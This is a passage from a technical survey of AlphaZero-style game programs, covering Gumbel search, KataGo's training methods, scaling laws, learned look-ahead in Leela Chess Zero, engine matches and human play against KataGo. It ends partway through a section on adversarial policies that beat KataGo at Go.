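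If unvisited moves are given a value of 0, PUCT returns to the first move on the third simulation and reaches the only good move on the fourth. The visit shares are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so playing in proportion to visits is worth 0.25, slightly more than playing from the prior. With fewer than four simulations, the good move gets no visits, so training on the visit shares lowers its prior.

AlphaZero's root noise will sometimes lead the search to the third move, but Danihelka and colleagues point out that the noise does not guarantee an improvement and can worsen a policy that was already optimal. Grill and colleagues' exact solution does no harm in this example, because it equals the prior when all three averages are 0. If the first two moves had returned 0.5, however, the third move's average would still be 0, and the solution would lower its probability even though the search had never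 simulated it.

### Gumbel AlphaZero's choice of moves

Danihelka and colleagues redesigned the search so that it improves the policy even with two simulations. For each legal move a, their program draws a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and computes g(a) = −log(−log u), which is a sample from the Gumbel distribution. It then adds log P(a), where P(a) is the move's prior probability. The move with the highest sum is exactly a random draw from the prior, and the n moves with the highest sums are n draws from the prior without replacement.

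The search evaluates these n moves and plays the one with the highest value of

g(a) + log P(a) + σ(q(a)),

where σ is any increasing function. Danihelka and colleagues use σ(q) = (50 + max N) · q, in which max N is the visit count of the most-visited move.

Suppose the random numbers in the example are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.9. Adding the logarithms of the priors gives 0.31, −1.70 and −0.71, so without search the program would play the first move. With two simulations, the search evaluates the moves with the two largest sums, the first and third. The third move is worth 1, which adds 51 to its sum, so the program plays it. The third move is among the two sampled in 49% of draws, so the search scores about 0.49 on average, compared with 0.2 for sampling from the prior and 0 for playing by visit counts.

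The proof of improvement is short. For any draw of the random numbers, the move the prior would play has the highest g(a) + log P(a), so it is always among the evaluated moves. Another move can overtake it only by having a larger σ(q), and therefore a value at least as high. So for the same random numbers, the program's move is never worse than the prior's, and averaging over all draws gives the inequality. The program must use the same random numbers in both steps, because fresh ones in the second step would count the prior twice.

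The guarantee assumes that the search has the exact value of each move it evaluates. In a real game it has only an estimate from the value network and a small tree, and one bad estimate can replace a good move with a bad one. The guarantee also holds only on average over random draws at a single position. Danihelka and colleagues found that in Go training games, playing moves in proportion to their visit counts worked better than always playing the move the search chose, so the proof does not cover move selection in those games.

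When there are more simulations than sampled moves, the program has to decide how to distribute them. PUCT comes from a bandit problem in which every poor play costs something. At the root, only the final choice matters, because no position above it averages the results. Gumbel AlphaZero therefore uses sequential halving, which divides the simulations equally among several rounds and drops the worse half of the moves after each one. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023), which applies the method to the design of chemical plants, spells out the schedule for 200 simulations and 16 moves:

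| Round | Moves left | Simulations per move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 3 | 48 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 48 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| 4 | 2 | 28 | 56 |

Each of the last two candidate moves ends with 49 simulations. Under PUCT, the move with the highest prior might have received most of the simulations before the others had been searched enough to compare fairly.

### Targets for moves without visits

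The training target could simply be the move that the search chose, and Danihelka and colleagues say that this would be enough for many applications. Their standard target uses more of the search's information. It first completes the list of action values by giving every unvisited move an estimate of the position's value under the prior. The target policy is then proportional to

P(a) · exp(σ(completed q(a))).

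Moves that did better than the estimate of the position's value gain probability, and moves that did worse lose it. Unvisited moves keep their probabilities relative to one another. If the visited moves' values and the position's value are exact, this policy is also guaranteed to improve on the network's own.

The position's value is a weighted average of the value network's estimate, which counts as one visit, and the results of the visited moves. In the three-move example, suppose the network estimates the position at 0.2 and the search has found that the first two moves are worth 0. The unvisited third move is then assigned (0.2 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.07. Multiplying this advantage by 51 raises the move's target probability from 0.20 to 0.88, whereas the visit counts would have lowered it to 0. If the third move is also worthless, later searches will visit it early and correct the mistake.

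A fuller version of the program uses the same formula below the root, where it simulates whichever move is furthest below its target share of the visits. Drawing moves at random from the target would add noise to the averages passed up the tree.

### How few simulations are enough

Danihelka and colleagues trained MuZero and Gumbel MuZero on 9×9 Go with 2, 4, 16, 32 or 200 simulations per move, then gave every trained program 800 simulations per move in test games. MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. These results come from two training runs per setting. On Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero failed with 4 or fewer, and Gumbel MuZero again learned with 2. The advantage shrinks with larger budgets. With 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero reached or exceeded MuZero's strength on full-sized Go, and the new search was no worse than AlphaZero in chess.

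The shortest search AlphaZero can learn from also depends on the implementation. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an AlphaZero program's win rates on 9×9 Go against a fixed opponent. It compares runs that had used the same total computation, so those with fewer simulations per move had played more moves.

| Simulations per move | 200 million evaluations | 400 million | 600 million | 800 million |
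|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| 4 | 16% | 35% | 51% | 61% |
| 8 | 20% | 39% | 56% | 69% |

This AlphaZero learned almost nothing with two simulations, as the three-move example would suggest, but it did learn with four. On the full-sized board, learning was fastest with 16 simulations, compared with 4, 64 and 256.

Gumbel AlphaZero has a weakness of its own. It multiplies every action value in a position by the same factor, so it trusts a move with one visit as much as a move with 49. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, adjust the factor for each move. Their new policy is proportional to

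P(a) · exp( A(a)/β · τ²/(τ² + σ_a²) ).

Here A(a) is the move's estimated advantage over the average value under the prior, and β controls how close the new policy stays to the prior. The constant τ² describes how much true advantages vary, and σ_a² is the variance of the estimate, assumed to be inversely proportional to the move's visit count. If σ_a² equals τ² after one visit, a move with one visit keeps half of its estimated advantage and a move with 49 visits keeps 98%.

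On 9×9 Go, this rule raised Gumbel AlphaZero's rating by 108 Elo points, averaged over five training runs. The lead grew to 277 points when the network also predicted a separate value for each move, which the search used for moves it had not visited. These predictions made ordinary Gumbel AlphaZero weaker, presumably because it gave them full weight even though they were less reliable. The derivation assumes that errors are independent and average to zero. A value network that misjudges a whole type of position violates this assumption, although Oren and colleagues found that the errors in their searches came reasonably close to satisfying it.

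Gumbel AlphaZero has also proved useful outside games. *PolarZero* (Hong, Rini and Barletta, 2025) used it to design a component of polar codes, a family of error-correcting codes. It found a 16×16 matrix whose decoding takes 17% less work than a handcrafted design with the same error exponent, a measure of how quickly the error rate falls as the code gets longer.

### KataGo's cheap and full searches

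For a given amount of computation, deeper searches give better policy targets but fewer finished games, and so fewer results for the value network to learn from. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) addressed this conflict in KataGo, an open-source Go program that, like AlphaZero, learns from self-play.

KataGo gives a randomly chosen quarter of its moves a full search, at first with 600 simulations, and the rest a short search with 100. Only positions with a full search become training examples. The short searches use no root noise, to make their moves as strong as possible. Four moves take about 900 simulations, instead of the 2,400 needed to search all of them fully. For the same computation, the program finishes about 2.7 times as many games and still produces two-thirds as many policy targets. After two days of training, Wu raised the simulation counts to 1,000 and 200.

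The second change separates exploration from the training target. Wu noticed that when root noise led the search to try a good move, the search often abandoned it after one poor evaluation. KataGo therefore forces at least √(2 · P(a) · N) visits to every root move that has already received one, where P(a) includes the noise and N is the total number of visits so far. A move with a noisy prior of 0.05 gets at least 8 visits in a search of 600. Most of these moves are bad and the network should not learn to play them, so after the search KataGo subtracts up to the forced number of visits from every move except the most-visited one. It stops subtracting at the point where PUCT would have chosen the move without forcing, and it drops moves left with a single visit.

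Wu saw no reason why the best distribution of visits for a search should also be the best training target. In informal tests, some selection formulas other than PUCT improved match play but disrupted training. He suspected that training benefits from PUCT's tendency to reproduce the prior when all moves have the same average value.

### Extra predictions

KataGo's network also learns to predict things that its search never uses: the opponent's next move (with a weight of 0.15 in the loss), the final score, and the owner of each point at the end of the game. The result of a game depends directly on the score and ownership. If a player loses because the network misjudged one corner, the result alone does not show where the error was. The ownership target produces large errors in that corner and small ones elsewhere, so the network needs fewer games to correct the mistake.

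Wu measured each method's effect by training the program for about two days without it and comparing the ratings after the same amount of self-play computation. The full program was rated 1,329. The last column gives an estimate of how much longer training would have taken without the method.

| Method removed | Rating without it | Speed-up from the method |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap and full searches | 1,242 | 1.37× |
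| Forced visits and their removal from targets | 1,276 | 1.25× |
| Predicting the opponent's move | 1,255 | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1,139 | 1.65× |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 1,153 | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and rules | 1,168 | 1.55× |

The six factors multiply to about 9.1. The first four, which change the searches and the training targets, multiply to 3.7, and the other two, which change the network's design and inputs, multiply to 2.5. These are estimates from single short runs. Wu expected the true total to be higher, because several methods became more useful as training went on.

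KataGo passed the final strength of ELF OpenGo, the independent reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs. It used about 1.4 GPU-years to ELF's 74, or about 50 times less computation. In a match with 1,600 simulations per move, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF. The measured methods explain only part of the reduction, and Wu attributes some of the remainder to differences in engineering. KataGo also began with a small, fast network and enlarged it three times during training. Far more computation still improves superhuman play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of attacks on KataGo, puts the training of the program's later networks at more than 15,000 GPU-days.

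### Chess on eight GPUs

Braun's chess program reached a rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move, on a scale that he set through matches against Stockfish 13 with fixed search limits. It trained for 2.5 days on eight GPUs, playing 3.25 million games. Renting the GPUs for that time would cost $43.20, not including the experiments that led to the final design.

KataGo's mixture of short and full searches did not help in chess. Braun gave a quarter of the moves 600 simulations and the others 150, so the short searches used 43% of the simulations but produced no policy targets. His chess games averaged about 104 moves, counting both sides, and the value network was already learning well, so extra game results helped less than in Go. The mixture also left GPUs partly idle, because only a few games still needed evaluations once the short searches had finished.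 The final program gives every recorded move the same number of simulations, which grows during training. Like KataGo, it forces some visits and removes them from the policy targets.

Braun then tried to give more simulations to the positions where they would matter most. A small addition to the network predicted how far the policy produced by each of several search budgets would be from that of a very deep search. At about the same average budget, the training targets came closer to the deep search's policies, but the resulting programs were 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than those trained with the same budget for every position. More than a third of the positions received only about 36% of the usual search, and their policies stayed near the prior. Braun suggests that these targets agreed with the deep search mainly because the network's own policy already favored the right moves, so training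 on them improved it little.

Another version stopped a search once further simulations seemed unlikely to matter. It skipped about 14% of the simulations but shortened the training cycle by only 3%, because self-play ran alongside training and much of the skipped work had not been delaying the cycle. The differences in strength were too small to measure.

An earlier version used reduced searches late in the game and left those positions out of the training data. As a result, the network failed to learn how to finish won games, and between 27% and 32% of games reached the length limit. These unfinished games got their value targets from a reduced search, so more than a third of new training positions had unreliable labels, which made the endgames even worse. Braun restored full searches in the endgame and added a full search at the length limit. The program recovered, though he changed several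 other settings at about the same time.

The final design kept one method that uses the difference between search and network. For 70% of its training examples, the program favours positions where the search changed the network's move probabilities most. It draws the other 30% evenly from all stored positions, since a large change can also come from noise or an outdated search. Braun tested most of these choices with single runs, so his results are more reliable as evidence of what worked in his program than of how much each part contributed.

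### Shorter games and training without search

Starting self-play games partway through can also save computation. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) notes that games on the full-sized Go board often exceed 250 moves, and that a program which always starts from the empty board must search through all the earlier moves to reach late positions. It estimates that AlphaZero's self-play for Go took roughly 1.5 million hours on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, or about 170 TPU-years. That is four times Wu's figure of 41 for the main run. Go-Exploit, a 2023 method by Trudeau and Bowling that starts games from stored positions, learned from fewer examples than AlphaZero and played better in Connect Four and 9×9 Go. Braun's restarts from archived positions use the same idea.

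The most radical way to reduce the number of evaluations is to train without any search. Boige and colleagues did this for values with a one-move lookahead. KLENT, the method in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trains a policy by balancing estimated action values against the distance from the current policy. Grill and colleagues found the same compromise in the visit counts. On 9×9 Go, AlphaZero needed between 3.2 and 4 billion evaluations to win about 89% of its games against the fixed opponent, while KLENT reached a comparable level with 800 million.

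## Measured gains in Go, chess and smaller games

Search strengthens a program such as AlphaGo Zero in two ways. During a game, it improves on the move the network would have chosen alone. In training, the network improves by learning from the results of earlier searches. A match result against another program reflects both effects, as well as differences in hardware and network design, so measuring each effect requires separate experiments.

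### The same network with and without search

After the three-day training run, DeepMind trained a second AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep, on 29 million games of self-play over about 40 days. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament in which every program had five seconds per move. They entered the raw network as a separate player that chose the move with the highest prior.

| Program | Hardware | Elo rating |
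|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | one evaluation per move | 3,055 |

Adding search to the same network raised its rating by 2,130 Elo points. In the 2016 AlphaGo, the program with full search was rated about 1,370 points above its policy network playing alone. By the Elo formula, a lead of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to one. No tournament can measure such odds directly, so the estimated lead depends on games against programs of intermediate strength and on the Elo formula holding across the whole range.

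The raw network is also strong. It rated 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which ran a full search on 176 GPUs, so its expected score against AlphaGo Fan is about 37%. Its expected score against AlphaGo Lee is about 2%.

### Strength against simulations per move

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how playing strength grows with search in Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, ranging in size from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play about 700 million games against one another. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards of these sizes, so Jones could set perfect play at a rating of 0 and measure how far below it each snapshot fell.

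Jones trained every network with 64 simulations per move, then tested selected snapshots on the 9×9 board with 1 to 512 simulations. Using one simulation is equivalent to playing with the raw network. Each snapshot's rating followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of simulations. The curve must flatten at the top because no amount of search can beat perfect play.

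*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) later took one of these snapshots, a network with two layers of 128 neurons each, and fitted its ratings with a formula that smoothly joins several power laws. The formula also predicted the ratings at larger search sizes that were left out of the fit. Training used 64 simulations throughout, so all the variation in this curve comes from search during play.

Training compute has a similarly regular effect. Between random play and perfect play, the Elo rating of the best network at each amount of compute rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 150 points, which gives an expected score of 70%. Jones rounds this to winning two games in three and compares it with a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. A player with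 twice the compute wins exactly two-thirds of these games. The match is only approximate, since ten times the compute adds 400 points in the toy game instead of 500, and Jones treats it as a possible coincidence.

Adding a row and a column to the board multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. On the 9×9 board, the fastest run came close to perfect play in a little under three hours on one consumer GPU. At the same rate of growth, an 11×11 board would take about six days. Curves fitted to the smaller boards predicted the results on larger ones, and the prediction error fell quickly as Jones added more board sizes to the fit.

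### Exchanging training for search

Jones also found that, on the 9×9 board, ten times as much training compute cut the search compute needed for a given playing strength by a factor of about fifteen. A program that needs 480 simulations per move to reach some rating would need about 32 with ten times the training, and about two with a hundred times. The savings stop at one simulation per move.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training. He explains the result by saying that a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network across all the positions it might meet. But training happens once and search happens at every move, so extra training is more worthwhile for a program that will play many games.

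The two rates together imply that, in Hex, ten times as much search adds about 425 Elo points, or roughly 130 per doubling. Averages for other programs are of the same order. Braun's chess program gained 1,593 points between no search and 100,000 simulations, or 96 per doubling. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in 0.4 seconds during its first training run. At that speed it would run 20,000 in five seconds, or somewhat fewer with the deeper network, so its gain of 2,130 points comes to around 150 per doubling. These averages don't show how the gain per doubling changes as search increases, and Elo points in different games are not exactly equivalent, but in all three cases the gain continued over many doublings.

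*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) extended the work to Connect Four and Pentago, a game of lining up five marbles on a board whose quarters rotate. Playing strength again grew as a power of training compute and as a power of network size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains that such laws let a developer predict which network size makes the best use of a given training budget.

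Neumann and Gros applied their curve to the published runs of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero and found both networks far too small for the compute DeepMind used to train them. If the law holds for Go, chess and shogi, networks up to a hundred times larger would have reached higher ratings with the same training time. Both learning curves also end in long stretches of very little improvement, whereas under the scaling law it is better to train a larger network and stop well before its strength levels off. They caution that Go, chess and shogi are much larger games than the two they tested and have different rules for winning.

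Small networks evaluate each position faster, which is a reason to prefer them. In the time a small network needs for 20,000 simulations, one a hundred times larger would complete about 200. At the rate measured in Hex, running fewer simulations would weaken play by about 850 points, so under a time limit the larger network is worth using only if its better evaluations add more than that.

### The learning curve and its controls

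AlphaGo Zero's first training run is the usual evidence for the value of training on search results. It started from random play and after 36 hours overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match with two hours per player, using 4 TPUs to AlphaGo Lee's 48. That score is compatible with any lead above roughly 600 Elo points, so it gives only a lower limit on the difference in strength.

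To test whether the same network could have learned as much from people, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict human moves on the KGS server, and gave it the same search. The human-trained player started out ahead, but the self-play version, AlphaGo Zero, beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The human-trained player remained weaker even though it predicted professionals' moves more accurately. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy that differs in kind from human play.

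During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered five joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals study. After 47 hours, the sequence it played most often was one of these, an early corner invasion common in professional games. Later it more often played a variation that professionals had not known.

However, the control does not isolate the effect of search. The self-play network had 4.9 million games to learn from and could generate more, whereas the KGS collection used to train the first AlphaGo held about 160,000, mostly played by amateurs. Some of the self-play network's advantage may come from having more examples, which self-play with weaker training targets could also have supplied.

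Network design also accounts for a large part of the progress since AlphaGo Lee. In the comparison of four architectures described earlier, the newest was roughly 1,200 Elo points stronger than the oldest. All four networks had learned from the same games and used the same search, with five seconds per move, so none of that lead comes from better training data. In the tournament, AlphaGo Zero led AlphaGo Lee by 1,446 points. One figure cannot simply be subtracted from the other, because AlphaGo Zero used a deeper network in the tournament and AlphaGo Lee had learned from weaker games. But much of the improvement that people credit to self-play would not have been possible with the 2016 network.

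### Look-ahead inside a chess network

A network trained on search results might learn only to recognise the kinds of move that searches tend to favour, or it might also learn to work out some of the continuation itself. Researchers have looked for signs of such lookahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's design. Its network learns from the visit counts and results of self-play games.

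Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied one of Leela's networks without search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and its attention heads copy information between squares. The network was rated above 2,600 on the website Lichess, where it played with one evaluation per move.

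The team selected about 22,500 chess puzzles that this network solved and a smaller version of it did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black must capture with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network calculates this line, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although no piece goes there until two moves later.

To test this, they ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered position in which the solution fails. They then replaced the activations of a single square in the first run with those from the second and recorded how much the probability of the correct move fell. In the tenth layer, replacing the activations of the third move's square reduced a probability of 50% to about 13% on average. Replacing those of the most influential of the 61 squares that play no part in the line reduced it to about 37%.

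One attention head often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Zeroing the single number that controls this connection, out of about 1.5 million, reduced a probability of 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves, and seem to help work out what that piece could do after the third move. A simple formula fitted to the activations identified the third move correctly in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for the same kind of formula on a network with random parameters, so the information came from what the network had learned.

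The evidence covers a single line of play in hard tactical puzzles that the network had solved, and leaves untested whether the network compares several lines, as a search would. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How far ahead it looks depends strongly on the position.

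Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied the network's final move-selection step to its intermediate layers to see which move it would play if it stopped there. Playing strength rose from an Elo rating of 609 after the first layer to 1,082 after the eleventh and 2,268 after the last. In thousands of puzzles, though, an intermediate layer preferred the winning move but the full network played a different one.

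Sandmann and colleagues compared 8,648 of these cases with 23,601 puzzles from the same selection that the network solved. In 87% of the cases the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network played a quiet move instead. The look-ahead still worked in these cases, according to the tests that Jenner and colleagues had used. The later layers increasingly favoured safe play, and when Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations against this preference, the network found the solution in 71.7% of the cases.

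In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. Comparing the two positions would have corrected the mistake, and a search does that within a few simulations once it has tried both moves. Sandmann and colleagues add that the network's training target would have put nearly all its weight on the solution. The search could solve these puzzles, but the network had not fully learned to reproduce the search's answers.

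Jenner and colleagues showed that Leela can look ahead, but they did not compare it with a similar network trained on other targets, so they did not establish whether training on the search's visit counts caused this ability.

### Learning values without a tree

Boige and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether a network can learn without search results. Their one-move program, described earlier, learns values without building a tree. They compared it with AlphaZero in Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, where a solver gives the true value of any position, so they could also measure both programs against perfect play.

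Nearly everything else was the same for both programs, including the kind of network, the number of training positions and the 2.4 million training steps. AlphaZero's network also had a policy output, and its versions ran between 32 and 512 simulations per move. During training, the one-move program played a random move 30% of the time and otherwise the move it rated highest. The team tuned the main exploration setting of each method, and trained the one-move program 20 times and each version of AlphaZero five times.

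They measured the average error of the value estimates and the regret, defined here as the difference between the true value of the best move and that of the move the program picked. A value function that rated every position 0.2 too high would have a large error but no regret, because it would still rank the moves correctly. They also counted how often the program got a worse result than the opening position allowed when it played a complete game against the solver.

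The one-move program learned more accurate values than AlphaZero in both Connect Four and Hex. More simulations improved AlphaZero's values, but the one-move program's lead still grew during training. In Connect Four, its regret and its results against the solver were close to those of the strongest AlphaZero versions. In Hex, it did better than all the AlphaZero versions on both measures.

The program's average scores against the 512-simulation AlphaZero were −0.09 ± 0.04 in Connect Four and +0.38 ± 0.09 in Hex, or about 45% and 69% of the points. The small deficit in Connect Four is probably real, given the uncertainty. To choose a move, the program evaluated at most 7 positions in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, while AlphaZero ran 512 simulations.

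On a mixture of mostly older GPUs, training for Connect Four took about two hours with the one-move program, and from three hours with 32 simulations to two days with 512 with AlphaZero. For Hex, the one-move program took about 20 hours and AlphaZero took from 20 hours to four days. Since both methods trained on equally many positions, AlphaZero had the larger compute budget and still learned less accurate values.

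To test whether their AlphaZero baseline was weak, Boige and colleagues compared it in Connect Four with an independently written AlphaZero that used a convolutional network, a design better suited to boards. The two performed at a similar level, but the comparison is loose because their training budgets also differed. There was no such check for Hex.

Two further experiments tested the value function separately from the way a program uses it. The first kept AlphaZero's policy and search but replaced its value estimates with those of the one-move program. The search made fewer mistakes against the solver at every budget in both games. The second experiment, in Connect Four, used each value function to guide a plain minimax search without a policy. Looking further ahead helped both, but the one-move program's values remained markedly better.

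Othello and 9×9 Go have no practical solver, so the opponent in those games was a published AlphaZero agent from the MiniZero framework. The one-move program improved steadily through training in both games but still lost to the searching agent. It evaluates every legal move once and cannot spend more effort on the two or three that matter. However, when the team used its values in the opponent's search, they again guided the search better than the opponent's own values.

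Boige and colleagues also suggest why the training stayed stable, even though such methods have a reputation for instability. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, and in a single-player problem this error passes from step to step. In a two-player game, the sign of the estimate reverses at each move, so an estimate that is too high for one player becomes too low for the other, and the errors may partly cancel. Boige and colleagues did not test this hypothesis.

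The experiments give strong evidence that a program can learn accurate values without a tree in small games, and weaker evidence that it can do so in Othello and 9×9 Go. They give less support to playing without search, since the advantage of looking only one move ahead disappeared as the number of legal moves grew. The experiments did not include full-sized Go, where a one-move lookahead from the first position takes 361 evaluations and yields one value target. A search with the same number of evaluations also yields a policy target.

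### AlphaZero's matches in chess and shogi

In a December 2017 paper, DeepMind reported matches between AlphaZero and the strongest programs of the time. In 100 games of chess against Stockfish 8, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. In 100 games of shogi against Elmo, the reigning computer champion, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million.

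Chess programmers objected to the match conditions. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, pointed out that both sides had exactly one minute per move, which made Stockfish's elaborate rules for spending more time on difficult moves useless. The year-old version of Stockfish also ran 64 search threads, more than anyone had tested properly, with only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined. Other critics added that Stockfish had no opening book, the store of prepared first moves that engines often use in competition.

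The journal version of the AlphaZero paper, published in December 2018, reported a new 1,000-game match against Stockfish that addressed most criticisms of the earlier match's conditions. Each side had three hours plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with 32 gigabytes of memory. These settings were close to those of the Top Chess Engine Championship. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won shorter matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against one that used an opening book. In shogi, it won 91% of its games against Elmo.

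AlphaZero's margin over Stockfish shrank under the better conditions of the second match. It scored 64% in the first match, a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 57% in the second, a lead of about 52. The second figure is more credible, though it too depends on hardware. AlphaZero ran its network on four TPUs, while Stockfish could use only ordinary processors, and there is no agreed way to judge when two such machines are equal. DeepMind published games but never released the program, so nobody else could repeat the test.

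### How chess engines divided by 2026

Leela Chess Zero beat Stockfish in the finals of two seasons of the public Top Chess Engine Championship, in 2019 and 2020. This independently confirmed that a large network with Monte Carlo tree search could beat alpha-beta search with a handwritten evaluation.

Stockfish's developers responded in 2020 by adopting a neural network while keeping alpha-beta search. The network is small, and its first layer is a sum over the pieces on the board. When a piece moves, the program adjusts the sum instead of recomputing it, so an ordinary processor can search many millions of positions per second. Stockfish has won every season since, including the one in 2026. Its opponent in that final, Reckless, also combines alpha-beta search with a small network of this kind.

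The best chess engines now fall into two groups. Stockfish and Reckless evaluate a huge number of positions with a network that takes little compute, and rely on alpha-beta to safely discard most of the tree. Leela evaluates far fewer positions with a network of at least a hundred million parameters, and relies on its priors to choose them well. Based on the 2026 championship, Sandmann and colleagues still describe Leela as the strongest engine in the second group.

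Chess suits alpha-beta engines because their fast evaluation and exact minimax search reliably find the sudden tactical losses described earlier. The championship cannot show which method is better in general, because its result depends on the processors and GPUs that the organisers provide. Stockfish's developers have also trained its network partly on data from Leela's self-play games, so the winning alpha-beta engine's evaluation comes partly from Monte Carlo tree search.

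### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

No alpha-beta Go program competes with the descendants of AlphaGo, and the open question has been how far ahead of human players they are. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in 2017, both without a handicap. In July 2026 the current number one, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap.

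The time limits also favoured Shin. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), reported that he had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute while Shin was thinking.

| Game | Date | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | KataGo won by resignation |
| 2 | 19 July | 299 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

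Shin clearly lost the first game, according to 이 (2026), *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, in the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. His two-stone handicap was worth about 17 points at the start, and in the second game he changed his approach to protect it. He chose a long, well-studied corner sequence that settled a large area early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He said afterwards that in the middle of the game he had thought he was losing. In the third game he again avoided large fights and protected his lead, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

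The same report put Shin's chance of winning the third game at 99% before the first move. Such estimates come from Go programs and assume that both players are as strong as the program. A person with the same lead can easily lose it against a much stronger opponent, as Shin did in the first game. Before the match, most observers expected KataGo to win because it had an overwhelming record against professionals at two stones.

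Before Shin's match, people had beaten KataGo without a handicap by steering it into positions that it misjudges, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called him the first human to defeat it. The match gives a rough estimate of KataGo's strength against ordinary strong play. With two stones, far more thinking time and an opponent that could not compute during his turns, the best human player was about level with KataGo or slightly ahead. Three games are too few to say more, and the handicap that would make them even could be a stone larger or smaller.

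## Positions and games where the trained players fail

A neural network that loses to amateurs beat KataGo almost every time on even terms. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how the network's designers trained it solely to beat KataGo. Shin Jinseo, a much stronger player, later beat the program with a handicap.

### An attack on KataGo

The attacker's designers kept AlphaZero's training loop but made two changes. A frozen copy of KataGo played the other side in every game, and only the attacker's moves became training examples, so the attacker learned to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. In the attacker's search, the program sampled KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy network. The designers had to run that network on positions of their choice, but they did not need its parameters. Training began against an early version of KataGo without search, and moved on to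 later versions and longer searches as the attacker's win rate rose.

The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It left a few stones inside KataGo's territory, KataGo passed because it was far ahead, and the attacker passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules KataGo used, the territory did not count because the stray stones were still on the board. The researchers stopped this by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result could still change, then repeated the attacker's training.

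The second attacker found a weakness in how KataGo judges groups of stones. In Go, a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which decides the game. Training this attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The table shows the attacker's results when it used 600 simulations per move against a version of KataGo without the ban on passing.

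| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| none (raw network) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the games and learned to carry out the attack by hand. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server, and won even after giving it nine handicap stones. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, a similar open-source program, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move. The trained attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without having trained against either.

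### Why more search did not remove the error

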